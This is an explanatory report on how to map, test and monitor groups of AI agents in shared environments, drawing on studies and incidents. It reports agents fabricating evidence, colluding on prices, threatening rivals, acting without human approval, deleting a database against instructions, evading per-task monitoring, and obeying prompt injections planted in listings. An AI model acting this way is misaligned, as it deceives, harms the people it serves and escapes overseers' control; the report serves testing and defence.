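# Testing, monitoring and assigning responsibility for many AI agents in shared digital environments

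## What multi-agent systems are and why testing each agent alone is not enough

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, joined to software that lets it carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A multi-agent system consists of two or more such agents, each able to affect what another does or knows. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and negotiate freight rates. As more companies do this, their agents increasingly interact with one another and with people in shared environments such as code repositories, marketplaces, message channels and public websites. Some failures arise only from these interactions, so a team that tests each agent by itself can miss them. After a loss, the team may also struggle to establish which agent or company is responsible. People who deploy agents therefore also need ways to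 test them together, monitor them in operation and decide in advance who is responsible for each one.

Every agent runs a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through a tool such as a web search or an ordering system, then observes the result and starts again. ("Plan" here describes outputs that would count as planning if a person produced them, and doesn't imply understanding.) For example, an agent that reorders stock might place an order, observe that no confirmation came, and plan a second attempt. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. It can also hold an action until a person approves it. The loop lets an agent try another approach when the first one fails, but it also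 means that anything the agent observes can change what it does next, including something another agent left in the shared environment.

### How agents become linked

The most obvious link between agents is a direct message, in which one agent sends another a request in ordinary language or a fixed data format. In a second arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, is in charge of others. It splits a job into pieces, starts a subagent for each piece and collects the results. Coding products already work this way. The orchestrator hands over some authority along with each task, which is called delegation. The subagents may all run from one specification, but each has its own working context and behaves as a separate agent.

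Agents can also affect each other through a file or a website that nobody set up as a channel between them. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a digital environment. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event when one, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, running Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file, named as if it were an export of the list, in a folder that all the agents could read, instead of reporting that there was no such list. The others took the file as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

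More capable agents have found such channels themselves. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. OpenAI's agents did something similar with filenames in a package manager, a store of software components, during their attack on the company Hugging Face. In both cases the agents were supposed to work independently, so a diagram of the intended connections would have shown none between them.

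### The parties and the reach of each

In a hypothetical marketplace with 200 agents, a retailer's agent sends an order, gets no reply before a timeout, and sends it again. A broker's agent passes on the repeat but drops the order number, and the supplier's agent does not check order numbers. The goods ship twice, at a loss of $300,000. Once the order has been resent, either the dropped number or the missing check would be enough to cause the second shipment. The supplier's agent cannot recognize a repeat without the order number, and it would not have checked the number if it had received one.

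Several parties are involved with those three agents. A developer builds the model or the agent. A deployer puts it to use, and here the retailer, the broker and the supplier each deploy one. A user gives it a task, as an employee would by telling the retailer's agent to restock. The company that runs the marketplace is the environment operator. Each agent also has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. One company can fill more than one role, so the retailer is both deployer and principal when its own agent buys on its behalf. Where an outside vendor runs the agent, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and its client as joint deployers of a single agent.

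How much any of these parties can do about a fault depends on whose boundary the link crosses. The framework of Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, built for the Australian government, is based on this point. It sorts systems into three governance tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. For example, an insurer might run its own claims pipeline, with one agent sorting claims and another assessing them. The insurer sets each agent's objectives and permissions, controls the channel between them, can record everything sent through it, and can shut the whole system down. It can also test all the agents together before launch. However, its staff cannot review decisions as fast as the agents make them.

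Federated governance binds several organisations to agreed rules, which the participants negotiate or an operator sets. The hypothetical marketplace is an example. The supplier can change its own agent to check order numbers, but it cannot inspect the broker's agent or logs. To make the broker keep the order number on a repeat order, the supplier relies on the marketplace's terms or on a message format that the marketplace's software enforces. The retailer also cannot cancel a completed order without the other side's cooperation.

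Open environments have no central authority. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, can check in to flights and work through customer-service systems across the web, with no register of approved counterparties. Its deployer decides which tools the agent has and how narrow its goals are, but cannot establish in advance who is behind the agent at the other end, or even whether there is an agent there. Reid and colleagues recommend treating every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile. A firm can then limit its agent's tools until the agent can do little damage, or confine the agent to counterparties that have voluntarily adopted shared standards for identity and reputation. The infrastructure for the second option is still immature.

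An organisation can become part of a multi-agent system without choosing to. When a customer sends an AI browser to a support agent built for human customers, the two form a two-agent system, even though the firm has changed nothing and its internal controls don't cover the customer's agent. Reid and colleagues say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but their own warning about customer service suggests that this is not always true.

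### Why safety does not add up from the parts

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote of agents inside a single organisation that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The duplicate order shows how this can happen. When the retailer's agent is tested alone, resending an order after a timeout seems sensible. When the supplier's agent is tested on a stream of distinct orders, it ships each one correctly. A careful tester could still catch the supplier's fault by sending the same order twice, but the reason to try this lies in the behaviour of the retailer's agent, which belongs to someone else.

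The number of possible interactions to check also grows faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents, 4,950 for 100, and 19,900 for the marketplace's 200. Most of those pairs may never interact, so the count is an upper limit on two-way links and by itself a poor measure of risk. It also leaves out chains of three or more agents, like the one the duplicate order passed through. Some failures also appear only after many rounds of interaction, so a question-and-answer test will miss them.

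Adding agents to check other agents helps less than one might hope, because the checkers can miss the same errors. Suppose three reviewing agents each miss 5 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error 0.0125 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), so one error in 8,000 gets through. If they always miss the same errors, one in 20 gets through, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

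Real reviewers fall somewhere between those two figures. A comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This figure does not measure how often two models are wrong together, so it cannot go straight into the calculation above. But it does make agreement between two models weaker evidence than it looks, and agents that run on the same model have even more in common. Mixing models only partly solves the problem, since the phantom list spread among the AI Village agents even though they came from more than one company.

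Anderson argues that a group of agents can lack a safety property that every member has, and can have a dangerous capability that no member has. One of his examples is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude split the operation into subtasks that looked harmless, and other Claude agents carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the harm when it was spread across the subtasks. Because people directed the campaign, it is better evidence about safeguards that judge one task at a time than about how agents behave without human direction.

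Groups of agents do not always outperform their members. Anderson also reports results from Anthropic in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents did for the same volume of text processed. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where an attacker gains by acting before defenders respond, but this is his judgement rather than a measured result. Developers have published little evidence that would settle the question. Apart from some basic checks for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation Anderson finds in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) is Vending Bench Arena, a competitive business simulation.

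### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A mathematical result supports the same point about corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let a person intervene or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from an existing model in which a single agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent does not know whether the payoff from acting is positive or negative, or how large it is, but switching off always yields zero. The person knows the payoff but sometimes chooses wrongly. The agent counts as corrigible if its expected payoff from waiting is at least as high as from either alternative.

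Waiting for a person's decision is useful when the agent is unsure about an action, because the person will usually block it if it is harmful. Suppose the agent's belief about the payoff follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent is corrigible, meaning it waits for the person, exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. The range of μ for which it waits therefore grows with the agent's uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes more error-prone.

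In the paper's example, two such agents share one overseer. Each agent controls an advertising campaign, and the overseer, a marketing manager, can approve or stop a campaign whose agent waits. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48, in arbitrary units, and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ² and β both set to 1, the threshold is 0.5, so each agent waits when the other is off, expecting 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting.

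The agents behave differently together. If the second agent launches, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting, because waiting lets the manager run only the second campaign. If the first agent launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching too and 0.03 from waiting. The only pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite choices where neither agent would gain by changing its own choice alone, is for both to launch without approval.

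An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives a simpler example outside the formal model. Two nations each run an AI system that responds to cyber threats, and each system would wait for approval if it were alone. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by matching what the other does, and it should expect a higher payoff from acting if it estimates the chance that the other will wait at less than one in three. Both systems could therefore pass an off-switch test when tested alone but still act without approval when they interact.

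Corrigibility carries over to a group of any number of agents when the value of two actions together equals the sum of their separate values. Small departures from that condition can break the group's corrigibility. Suppose running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15 to the sum. An agent that expects 0.40 from its own action waits when alone, because 0.40 is below the threshold of 0.5. When the other agent acts, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, so it no longer waits.

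The theorem rests on narrow assumptions. Two agents choose at the same moment and cannot communicate, though each knows what the other believes. They share one real payoff, differ only in their beliefs about it, and answer to a single fallible person. In the advertising example, the margin in favour of waiting is only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues say they found the effect across many other ways of combining payoffs, but they leave those plots to an extended version. The example also lets each agent override the manager's off switch, which a deployer could prevent with software that refuses any launch without approval. The theorem shows that a group of agents may not defer to a person even when each agent would do so alone, but it does not estimate how often deployed agents would fail in this way.

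### How far firms had gone by mid-2026

For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and concluded that "multi-agent coordination by design is rare". Most firms had several agents but had not connected them. Inside companies, the agents mainly helped staff with code, research and scheduling, where a person or a program could check the output. The main exceptions were coding products that start their own subagents, and assistants that came into contact through shared documents, calendars or codebases.

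Agents that faced customers worked under much tighter limits. In some systems, one agent routed a query to a specialist agent, but this was usually a single hand-off with the full context attached, and often only one agent was active at a time. The failures described above have few chances to occur in such systems. Even agents that negotiate with other companies have usually dealt with a person. Pactum's agents bargain with Walmart's suppliers, who are human, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with freight carriers, who are mostly human.

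These consultations cover a selected group of firms at one point in time, and Reid and colleagues give no count that could be used to estimate how common any arrangement is. Outside these firms, consumers can run OpenClaw without approval from a risk department, and some of their agents have begun to appear as customers of company services. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to pay for purchases. If this pattern holds, the first multi-agent system many firms encounter will be one that nobody designed, such as two employees' assistants editing the same document or a customer's agent at the other end of a support chat.

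## Mapping the system and choosing which failures to test for

Testing a multi-agent system starts with mapping it, because a system that nobody designed has no diagram, and even a designed one can differ from its diagram. The team lists the agents, draws every link through which one can affect another, and marks where one agent's output becomes another's instruction. It then lists what could fail at each link, ranks those failures by severity, likelihood and reversibility, and turns the highest-ranked ones into test scenarios. An off-the-shelf test suite cannot replace this work because it was not designed for this particular system.

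### Drawing the map

The inventory needs one line for each agent, listing the model it runs on, its principal, its permissions (which tools it may use, what it may spend, which data it may read) and the channels it reads from and writes to. The model matters because two agents on the same model may make the same mistake, and permissions matter because an agent that can spend money can do more damage than one that only drafts text. The team should also mark any agent that may start others, because the inventory will be out of date as soon as one does.

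The team can find most of the links from the list of channels. Agent A has a link to agent B whenever A can write something that B reads, whether or not anyone meant them to communicate. For every shared folder, repository, calendar, inbox and public page, the team checks who writes to it and who reads it. A folder that four agents can read and write creates 12 one-way links. The phantom contact list in the AI Village spread through a folder like this.

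Some links carry no information. Reid and colleagues give the example of several agents that share one daily allowance of calls to an outside service. If each agent calls the service whenever it helps with its own task, the allowance runs out early and they all stall, including those that used little.

Agents can also create links after the map is finished. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs that used a prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. The injection led an OpenClaw agent to set up a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. The map should therefore record which agents can follow a web address, install a plugin or open a new channel.

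Links need the most attention when the receiving agent acts on what it receives. Reid and colleagues note that developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. An agent without permission to issue refunds can request one from an agent that has permission, and the second agent may issue it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. For each such link, the team should record whose authority the receiving agent uses when it acts.

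Missing information can also change what an agent does. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. A form with empty fields for both details would have made the agent stop and ask for them. A missing reply can also trigger an action, as it does in the marketplace.

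### Choosing a list of failures to check

After mapping the system, the team asks what could go wrong at each link. A published classification of failures is a useful checklist, though the main ones cover different questions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether cooperation between them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers' agents keeping prices high at the customers' expense.

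Their own experiment shows how miscoordination can arise between agents that each follow sensible rules. They trained one copy of the model GPT-3.5 to follow American driving conventions and pull right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow Indian conventions and pull left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers chose conflicting conventions, the failure rate does not show how often deployed agents will clash. But testing each copy separately against its own country's rules would probably not have revealed the problem.

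Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change to one agent or link alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or users' choices favour harmful behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another;
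- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises;
- emergent agency, where a group has goals or capabilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security, meaning the attacks and weaknesses that come with having many agents.

Hammond and colleagues use these factors to cover failures that come from an agent's incompetence or vulnerability, and reserve the three main categories for agents that competently pursue their objectives. The marketplace loss doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resembles miscoordination, because all three firms wanted one order delivered once, but the supplier's missing check is a defect. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. A team that moves to a newer model should therefore keep its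 tests for conflict and collusion.

The 2025 paper by Reid and colleagues covers a narrower case, in which one organisation controls every agent, and it concentrates on unreliable agents more than deceptive ones. It lists six failure modes. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's error spreads to others. Communication failures include misreadings, lost information and conversations that loop. Monoculture collapse happens when agents on similar models all fail on the same input. Conformity bias happens when agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. An agent with a deficient theory of mind makes wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or will do. In mixed motive dynamics, agents that each pursue a reasonable goal together produce a poor result.

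The risk from a failure mode depends on how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. The 2025 paper leaves deployers to judge severity, because the same failure can be trivial in one business and ruinous in another. A team therefore cannot rely on a published list to rank its risks.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues set out a causal chain. A risk factor makes a failure more likely, a failure mode is the specific way the system fails, and a consequence is the harm that follows. They classify shared models and conformity bias, which were failure modes in the 2025 paper, as risk factors. These can lead to a failure called false consensus, in which agents agree on a wrong answer. False consensus is easier to test for, because a tester can count how often a panel of agents agrees on an answer the tester knows is wrong.

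The chain also shows what each safeguard does. Suppose several agents review insurance claims together. Using different models and hiding each agent's answer from the others until all have answered are prevention controls, because they act before the failure. Detecting and reversing a wrongly approved claim is recovery. Feeding in claims with known errors is assurance, because it checks whether the other safeguards work. Logging every agent's answer is a foundational control, because the other safeguards depend on the log even though it prevents nothing by itself.

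Each classification helps with a different decision. Hammond and colleagues' classification helps a tester choose the agents' objectives, since a scenario where all agents share a goal cannot reveal conflict. The six failure modes from 2025 make a quick checklist for a company's internal pipeline. The 2026 chain is the most useful for choosing safeguards because it also identifies who can apply each one.

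A marketplace operator or a regulator may also need to consider harm to a large part of society. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) classify such risks in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, using scenarios such as trading agents that move together in an electricity market and make its prices volatile. They also developed Agentology, a graphical notation for drawing these systems. A retailer with one purchasing agent will find this work less useful and can map its system with boxes and arrows.

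### The marketplace, from map to tests

The map of the duplicate order starts with the retailer's agent, which sends orders to the broker's agent. The broker's agent passes them to the supplier's agent, which has the goods shipped. Confirmations come back the same way. Each order is an instruction, and a missing confirmation acts as one too. The marketplace's other 197 agents also belong on the map, because the retailer's agent may read listings that some of them wrote.

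The team then rates the severity and likelihood of each possible failure. Severity should describe the harm at the end of the chain if no other agent catches the error. A late confirmation looks trivial by itself, but here it led to a loss of $300,000. If nobody has data on likelihood, "unknown" is better than "low", because a low rating can remove a failure from the plan without any evidence.

Reversibility needs its own column because it affects which safeguards can still help. Undoing a completed order takes the other side's cooperation, a contract or the law, and Reid and colleagues point out that these are all much slower than the agents. Recovery can do little about such a failure, so the team has more reason to test for it before deployment.

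The ratings below are illustrative judgements for the hypothetical marketplace.

| Link | Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Can the firms undo it? | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier to retailer, through the broker | A confirmation comes after the timeout, and the retailer's agent orders again | High | High | Yes, until the goods ship | Retailer |
| Broker to supplier | The repeat order loses its order number | High | Unknown | Yes, until the goods ship | Broker, or the marketplace through a required message format |
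| Supplier to its warehouse | The supplier's agent ships a repeat order without checking the number | High | High | Only if both sides cooperate | Supplier |
| Other sellers' listings to retailer | Hidden text in a listing makes the retailer's agent change an order | High | Medium | Yes, until the goods ship | Retailer |
| Supplier to retailer, through the broker | The supplier's agent delays confirmations because repeat orders raise its sales | High | Unknown | Only if both sides cooperate | Supplier, or the marketplace through its rules |
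| Marketplace prices to all buying agents | Many agents switch to the same supplier at once | Medium | Unknown | Partly | Marketplace |

The late confirmation, the lost number and the missing check form one chain, so a single scenario can test them together. Hidden instructions and deliberate delays each need their own scenario. Mass switching ranks last here because buyers can switch back and only the marketplace could assemble enough agents to test it.

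The duplicate-order scenario has no attacker. Testers hold back one confirmation until the retailer's agent has timed out, and the system passes if the goods ship only once. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing such faults, including delayed replies and malformed messages, where agents hand over work, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers.

Testers should run four versions, with the order number kept or dropped and the supplier's check present or absent. Only the version with both the number and the check should produce a single shipment. A team that fixed only one fault would still see two shipments and might wrongly conclude that the fix was useless. The testers also need a control case in which the retailer wants two orders that are identical except for their order numbers. Without it, a supplier's agent that rejected every similar order would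 pass.

For the attack scenario, testers place an instruction in a product listing for any agent reading it to order a second batch and copy the instruction into its message to the broker. They record whether the retailer's agent obeys and whether the instruction reaches the broker's and supplier's agents. Testing the retailer's agent alone would not show whether the instruction spreads. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts like this in 72 hours on Moltbook, a public social platform for AI agents.

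To test for deliberate delay, testers change the supplier's incentives. They instruct the supplier's agent to maximise sales, let it observe that late confirmations lead to repeat orders, and measure whether its replies slow down over many orders. The retailer would see a late reply followed by two shipments, as in the scenario without an attacker, but the remedy could differ. A longer timeout would help with a slow network, but an agent that profits from delay might wait longer. If the marketplace enforced a check on order numbers, delay would no longer bring in extra sales.

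### Checking the plan against past incidents

A finished plan can still leave out whole kinds of failure, and records of past incidents can help a team find these gaps. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, used such records to look for gaps in InjecAgent, a suite of prompt-injection tests. Their registry holds 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and vulnerabilities, labelled by the kind of system involved (its attack surface) and by what triggered the event. They gave InjecAgent's test cases the same labels and compared them with the registry's records.

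InjecAgent combines 17 tools that a user's agent might call with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases. Of these, 434 resemble attacks on enterprise assistants, 434 on browser agents and 186 on coding agents. None falls under the registry's other nine attack surfaces, which include multi-agent systems, memory stores and plugins. In every case, the trigger is an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns. The registry, by contrast, contains 92 failures that no adversary set off, and 87 of them did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone.

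Only 38 of the 92 failures are evidence about language-model agents, and 34 of those did real harm. In 44 of the others, the system was a physical machine that does not run on generative AI, and in the remaining 10 the agent did not itself take the action.

The count of three surfaces out of twelve also depends on how Kumar and colleagues classified InjecAgent's cases. The cases run in a generic test program, which taken literally would count as one surface, agent frameworks, but they counted surfaces by which deployed products the tools resembled. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products. InjecAgent covers no failures that occur without an attacker, no matter how one counts surfaces, because its designers put an attacker in every case. It is a test of prompt injection, so this gap matters only if a team relies on it to test for every kind of failure.

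A team can check its own plan by giving each scenario the same labels. In the marketplace, InjecAgent would cover the hidden listing text but miss the duplicate order. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures without an adversary by disturbing the workload, stored state, permissions or recovery process. The delayed confirmation tests recovery from a lost reply, but the hazard table includes no change of permissions.

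In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. To test for this failure, the retailer could add a scenario in which it lowers its agent's limit between the first order and the repeat.

The team should not use counts in the registry to decide which tests come first, because the counts reflect who publishes, and a single research site supplies the largest block of records. Reid and colleagues add that firms rarely report the subtler failures they find internally. If the records show a kind of failure that the plan does not cover, the team should add a test or write down why it did not. But a lack of public records is not a good reason to drop a failure that the team found on its own map.

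## Testing groups of agents in simulation

In a simulation, testers put several agents into an artificial copy of a shared environment, give them tasks and record what they do. Each complete run is called an episode. If the copy is properly sealed off from real systems, the agents can't do any damage outside it. The testers can also repeat a situation hundreds of times while changing one condition. However, the testers invent the setting, so their choices can determine the result.

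### Choosing the agents, the setting and the measure

The number of agents should depend on the failure being tested. Three agents are enough to reproduce the duplicate order in the marketplace, because only three handled it. Testing whether buyers all switch to one supplier at once needs dozens of agents, since a single buyer's switch changes little. Testers can run every agent on the same model, which is simple to set up and good at exposing shared errors, but this makes the group more uniform than a real marketplace.

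The agents can share a goal, compete, or have tasks that cannot all succeed. Testers then decide how the agents can affect one another, whether through private messages, a shared forum, common files or only public prices. Running the same test with and without one of these channels shows whether a failure depends on that channel.

Some failures take a long time to develop. For instance, a supplier's agent needs many orders to learn to profit from late confirmations. According to a slide that the testing company Andon Labs showed at the AI Engineer (2026) conference, its business simulations Vending-Bench 2 and Vending-Bench Arena run for 2,000 turns each, while the other benchmarks on the slide run for 175 or fewer.

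An agent's starting information matters as much as its goal. If the testers tell the retailer's agent that the confirmation is just late, it will probably wait, and the system will pass only because the agent was told this. The testers also have to decide whether to tell the agents that others are present, what those others want, and that a source might lie.

Finally, the testers need a measure for the whole group, such as how many times the goods ship. They also need a record of how the group reached that result, because two episodes can end the same way even though the agents did much more harm in one of them.

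### Comparing the group with something else

A failure rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports an experiment that shows this. Forty-five agents running on the model Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model works with. Agents working independently on the same model found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens. The group therefore seems to have found about three times as many flaws per token.

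However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, while the group could search anywhere. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core code, the two methods performed about equally well per token, which is the result Anderson reported. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so a security team might still gain from using both.

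Fixed rules make a useful comparison because testers know exactly what they do. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe, relying on four scripted informants. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. The informants' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one; otherwise, even a perfect reasoner could not have identified the liar.

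Anthropic compared the agent with a rule that trusted every report and with a rule that ignored an informant once two others had contradicted it. The first rule provides a baseline for blind trust, and the second gives a rough estimate of how much better an agent could do with the evidence it had. In the route-choosing version, accuracy fell as the informant lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models, a smaller line of Claude models, fell to 62 per cent. The scripted liar never changed its methods, so an informant that adapts to the agent might reduce accuracy further.

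Testers can also compare a group with a single agent that has all the information. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as which candidate to hire, among groups of four agents. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the decision and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups running the other models.

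A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the decision was easy enough. The groups therefore failed because they did not share or use what each member knew. If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31 per cent of the time (5/16). Most models did little better, and some did worse.

The two experiments show a trade-off. An agent that is more sceptical of its sources will catch more lies, but it may also dismiss a colleague who has the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that adjusting an agent's overall level of trust would fix one problem but worsen the other. A team that instructs its agents to be more suspicious should therefore rerun both kinds of test.

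In the marketplace, the team could compare the three firms' agents with a single agent that places, forwards and ships the order itself. If the single agent ships the order once and the three agents ship it twice, the hand-offs between the three are the likely cause.

### Groups that share a goal

The largest groups in Anthropic's experiments, with 10 to 80 agents each, had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups were simply told to form teams, some had set roles, and others had one agent as chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

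The games were all poor, so Anthropic could not use their quality to judge which groups had worked well together. It instead measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the agents merged into the main version, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The merged share fell as groups grew, most steeply for these two models. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. A tester who looked only at the merge rate would have mistaken agents that kept to their own files for good collaborators.

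Agents running on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This was harmless, but the same tendency did damage when agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Requesting slots this often might help one agent if the others held back, but here they all did it.

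Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents can agree on rules might help, but says this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all betrayed one another at the same time even though they could communicate.

Agents can also behave less ethically in a team than they do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consultancy advised a client on a business problem modelled on a case where a US federal agency had penalised a company. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, a business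 goal conflicted with an ethical one. For example, the news recommender could gain views by promoting false stories.

The single agent was a fair comparison because it ran on the same model, and in the consultancy tasks it was also told to simulate a discussion among the same roles. Another model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and ethics. The ethics score measured adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how it wants Claude to behave. On a scale from 0 to 1, consultancies running on Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than the single agent for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics. Software teams scored about 0.15 lower than the single agent for ethics.

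When Shen and colleagues removed refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score, 78 per cent of the ethics gap between single agents and groups remained, so more frequent refusals by single agents don't explain most of it. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing the grading model's scores also found the groups' work less ethical, at 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent split the job into narrow tasks and often left out the ethical limits, so an agent preparing financial projections did not consider whether the plan was lawful. When some agents did object, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 different organisations of 3 to 16 agents and found that the structure made little difference, so a team cannot expect to solve the problem by reorganising its agents.

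The result does not hold for every model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Better training of the individual model thus carried over to the group in some tasks but not others.

Shen and colleagues found little or no gap between single agents and groups in most tasks with OpenAI's GPT models. This is only weakly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini often could not follow the instructions for sending emails. The researchers also designed the tasks to force a choice between profit and ethics, so the size of the gap does not show how often ordinary teams of agents would behave badly.

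### Groups whose goals conflict

Agents that are meant to compete can collude instead. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, which all paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

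The second result is harder to interpret because sellers with identical costs may also end up charging the same price when they compete, as each undercuts the others until almost no profit is left. Testers should therefore measure how far prices stay above cost, as well as whether they match. But the experiment shows that blocking private messages is not enough to stop agents from coordinating, which also matters for anyone monitoring a real marketplace.

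Vending-Bench Arena tests competition over a longer period. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the Arena builds on a single-agent test in which the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers. In the Arena, agents run rival businesses in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

The Arena has also provided some evidence about how training affects behaviour. Anderson reports that after Anthropic began training Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the Arena. Anthropic blamed the combination of that training and other, business-specific training. It left both out of Opus 4.8, and Anderson says the behaviours disappeared.

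Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company could not find the deception and power-seeking it had seen in earlier models. Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and it made less money.

Opus 4.8 may have differed from earlier models in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the removed training was the whole cause. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, including against prompt injection, although added safeguards closed the gap in practice. Removing the training might have caused this weakness, but no published evidence so far establishes that it did.

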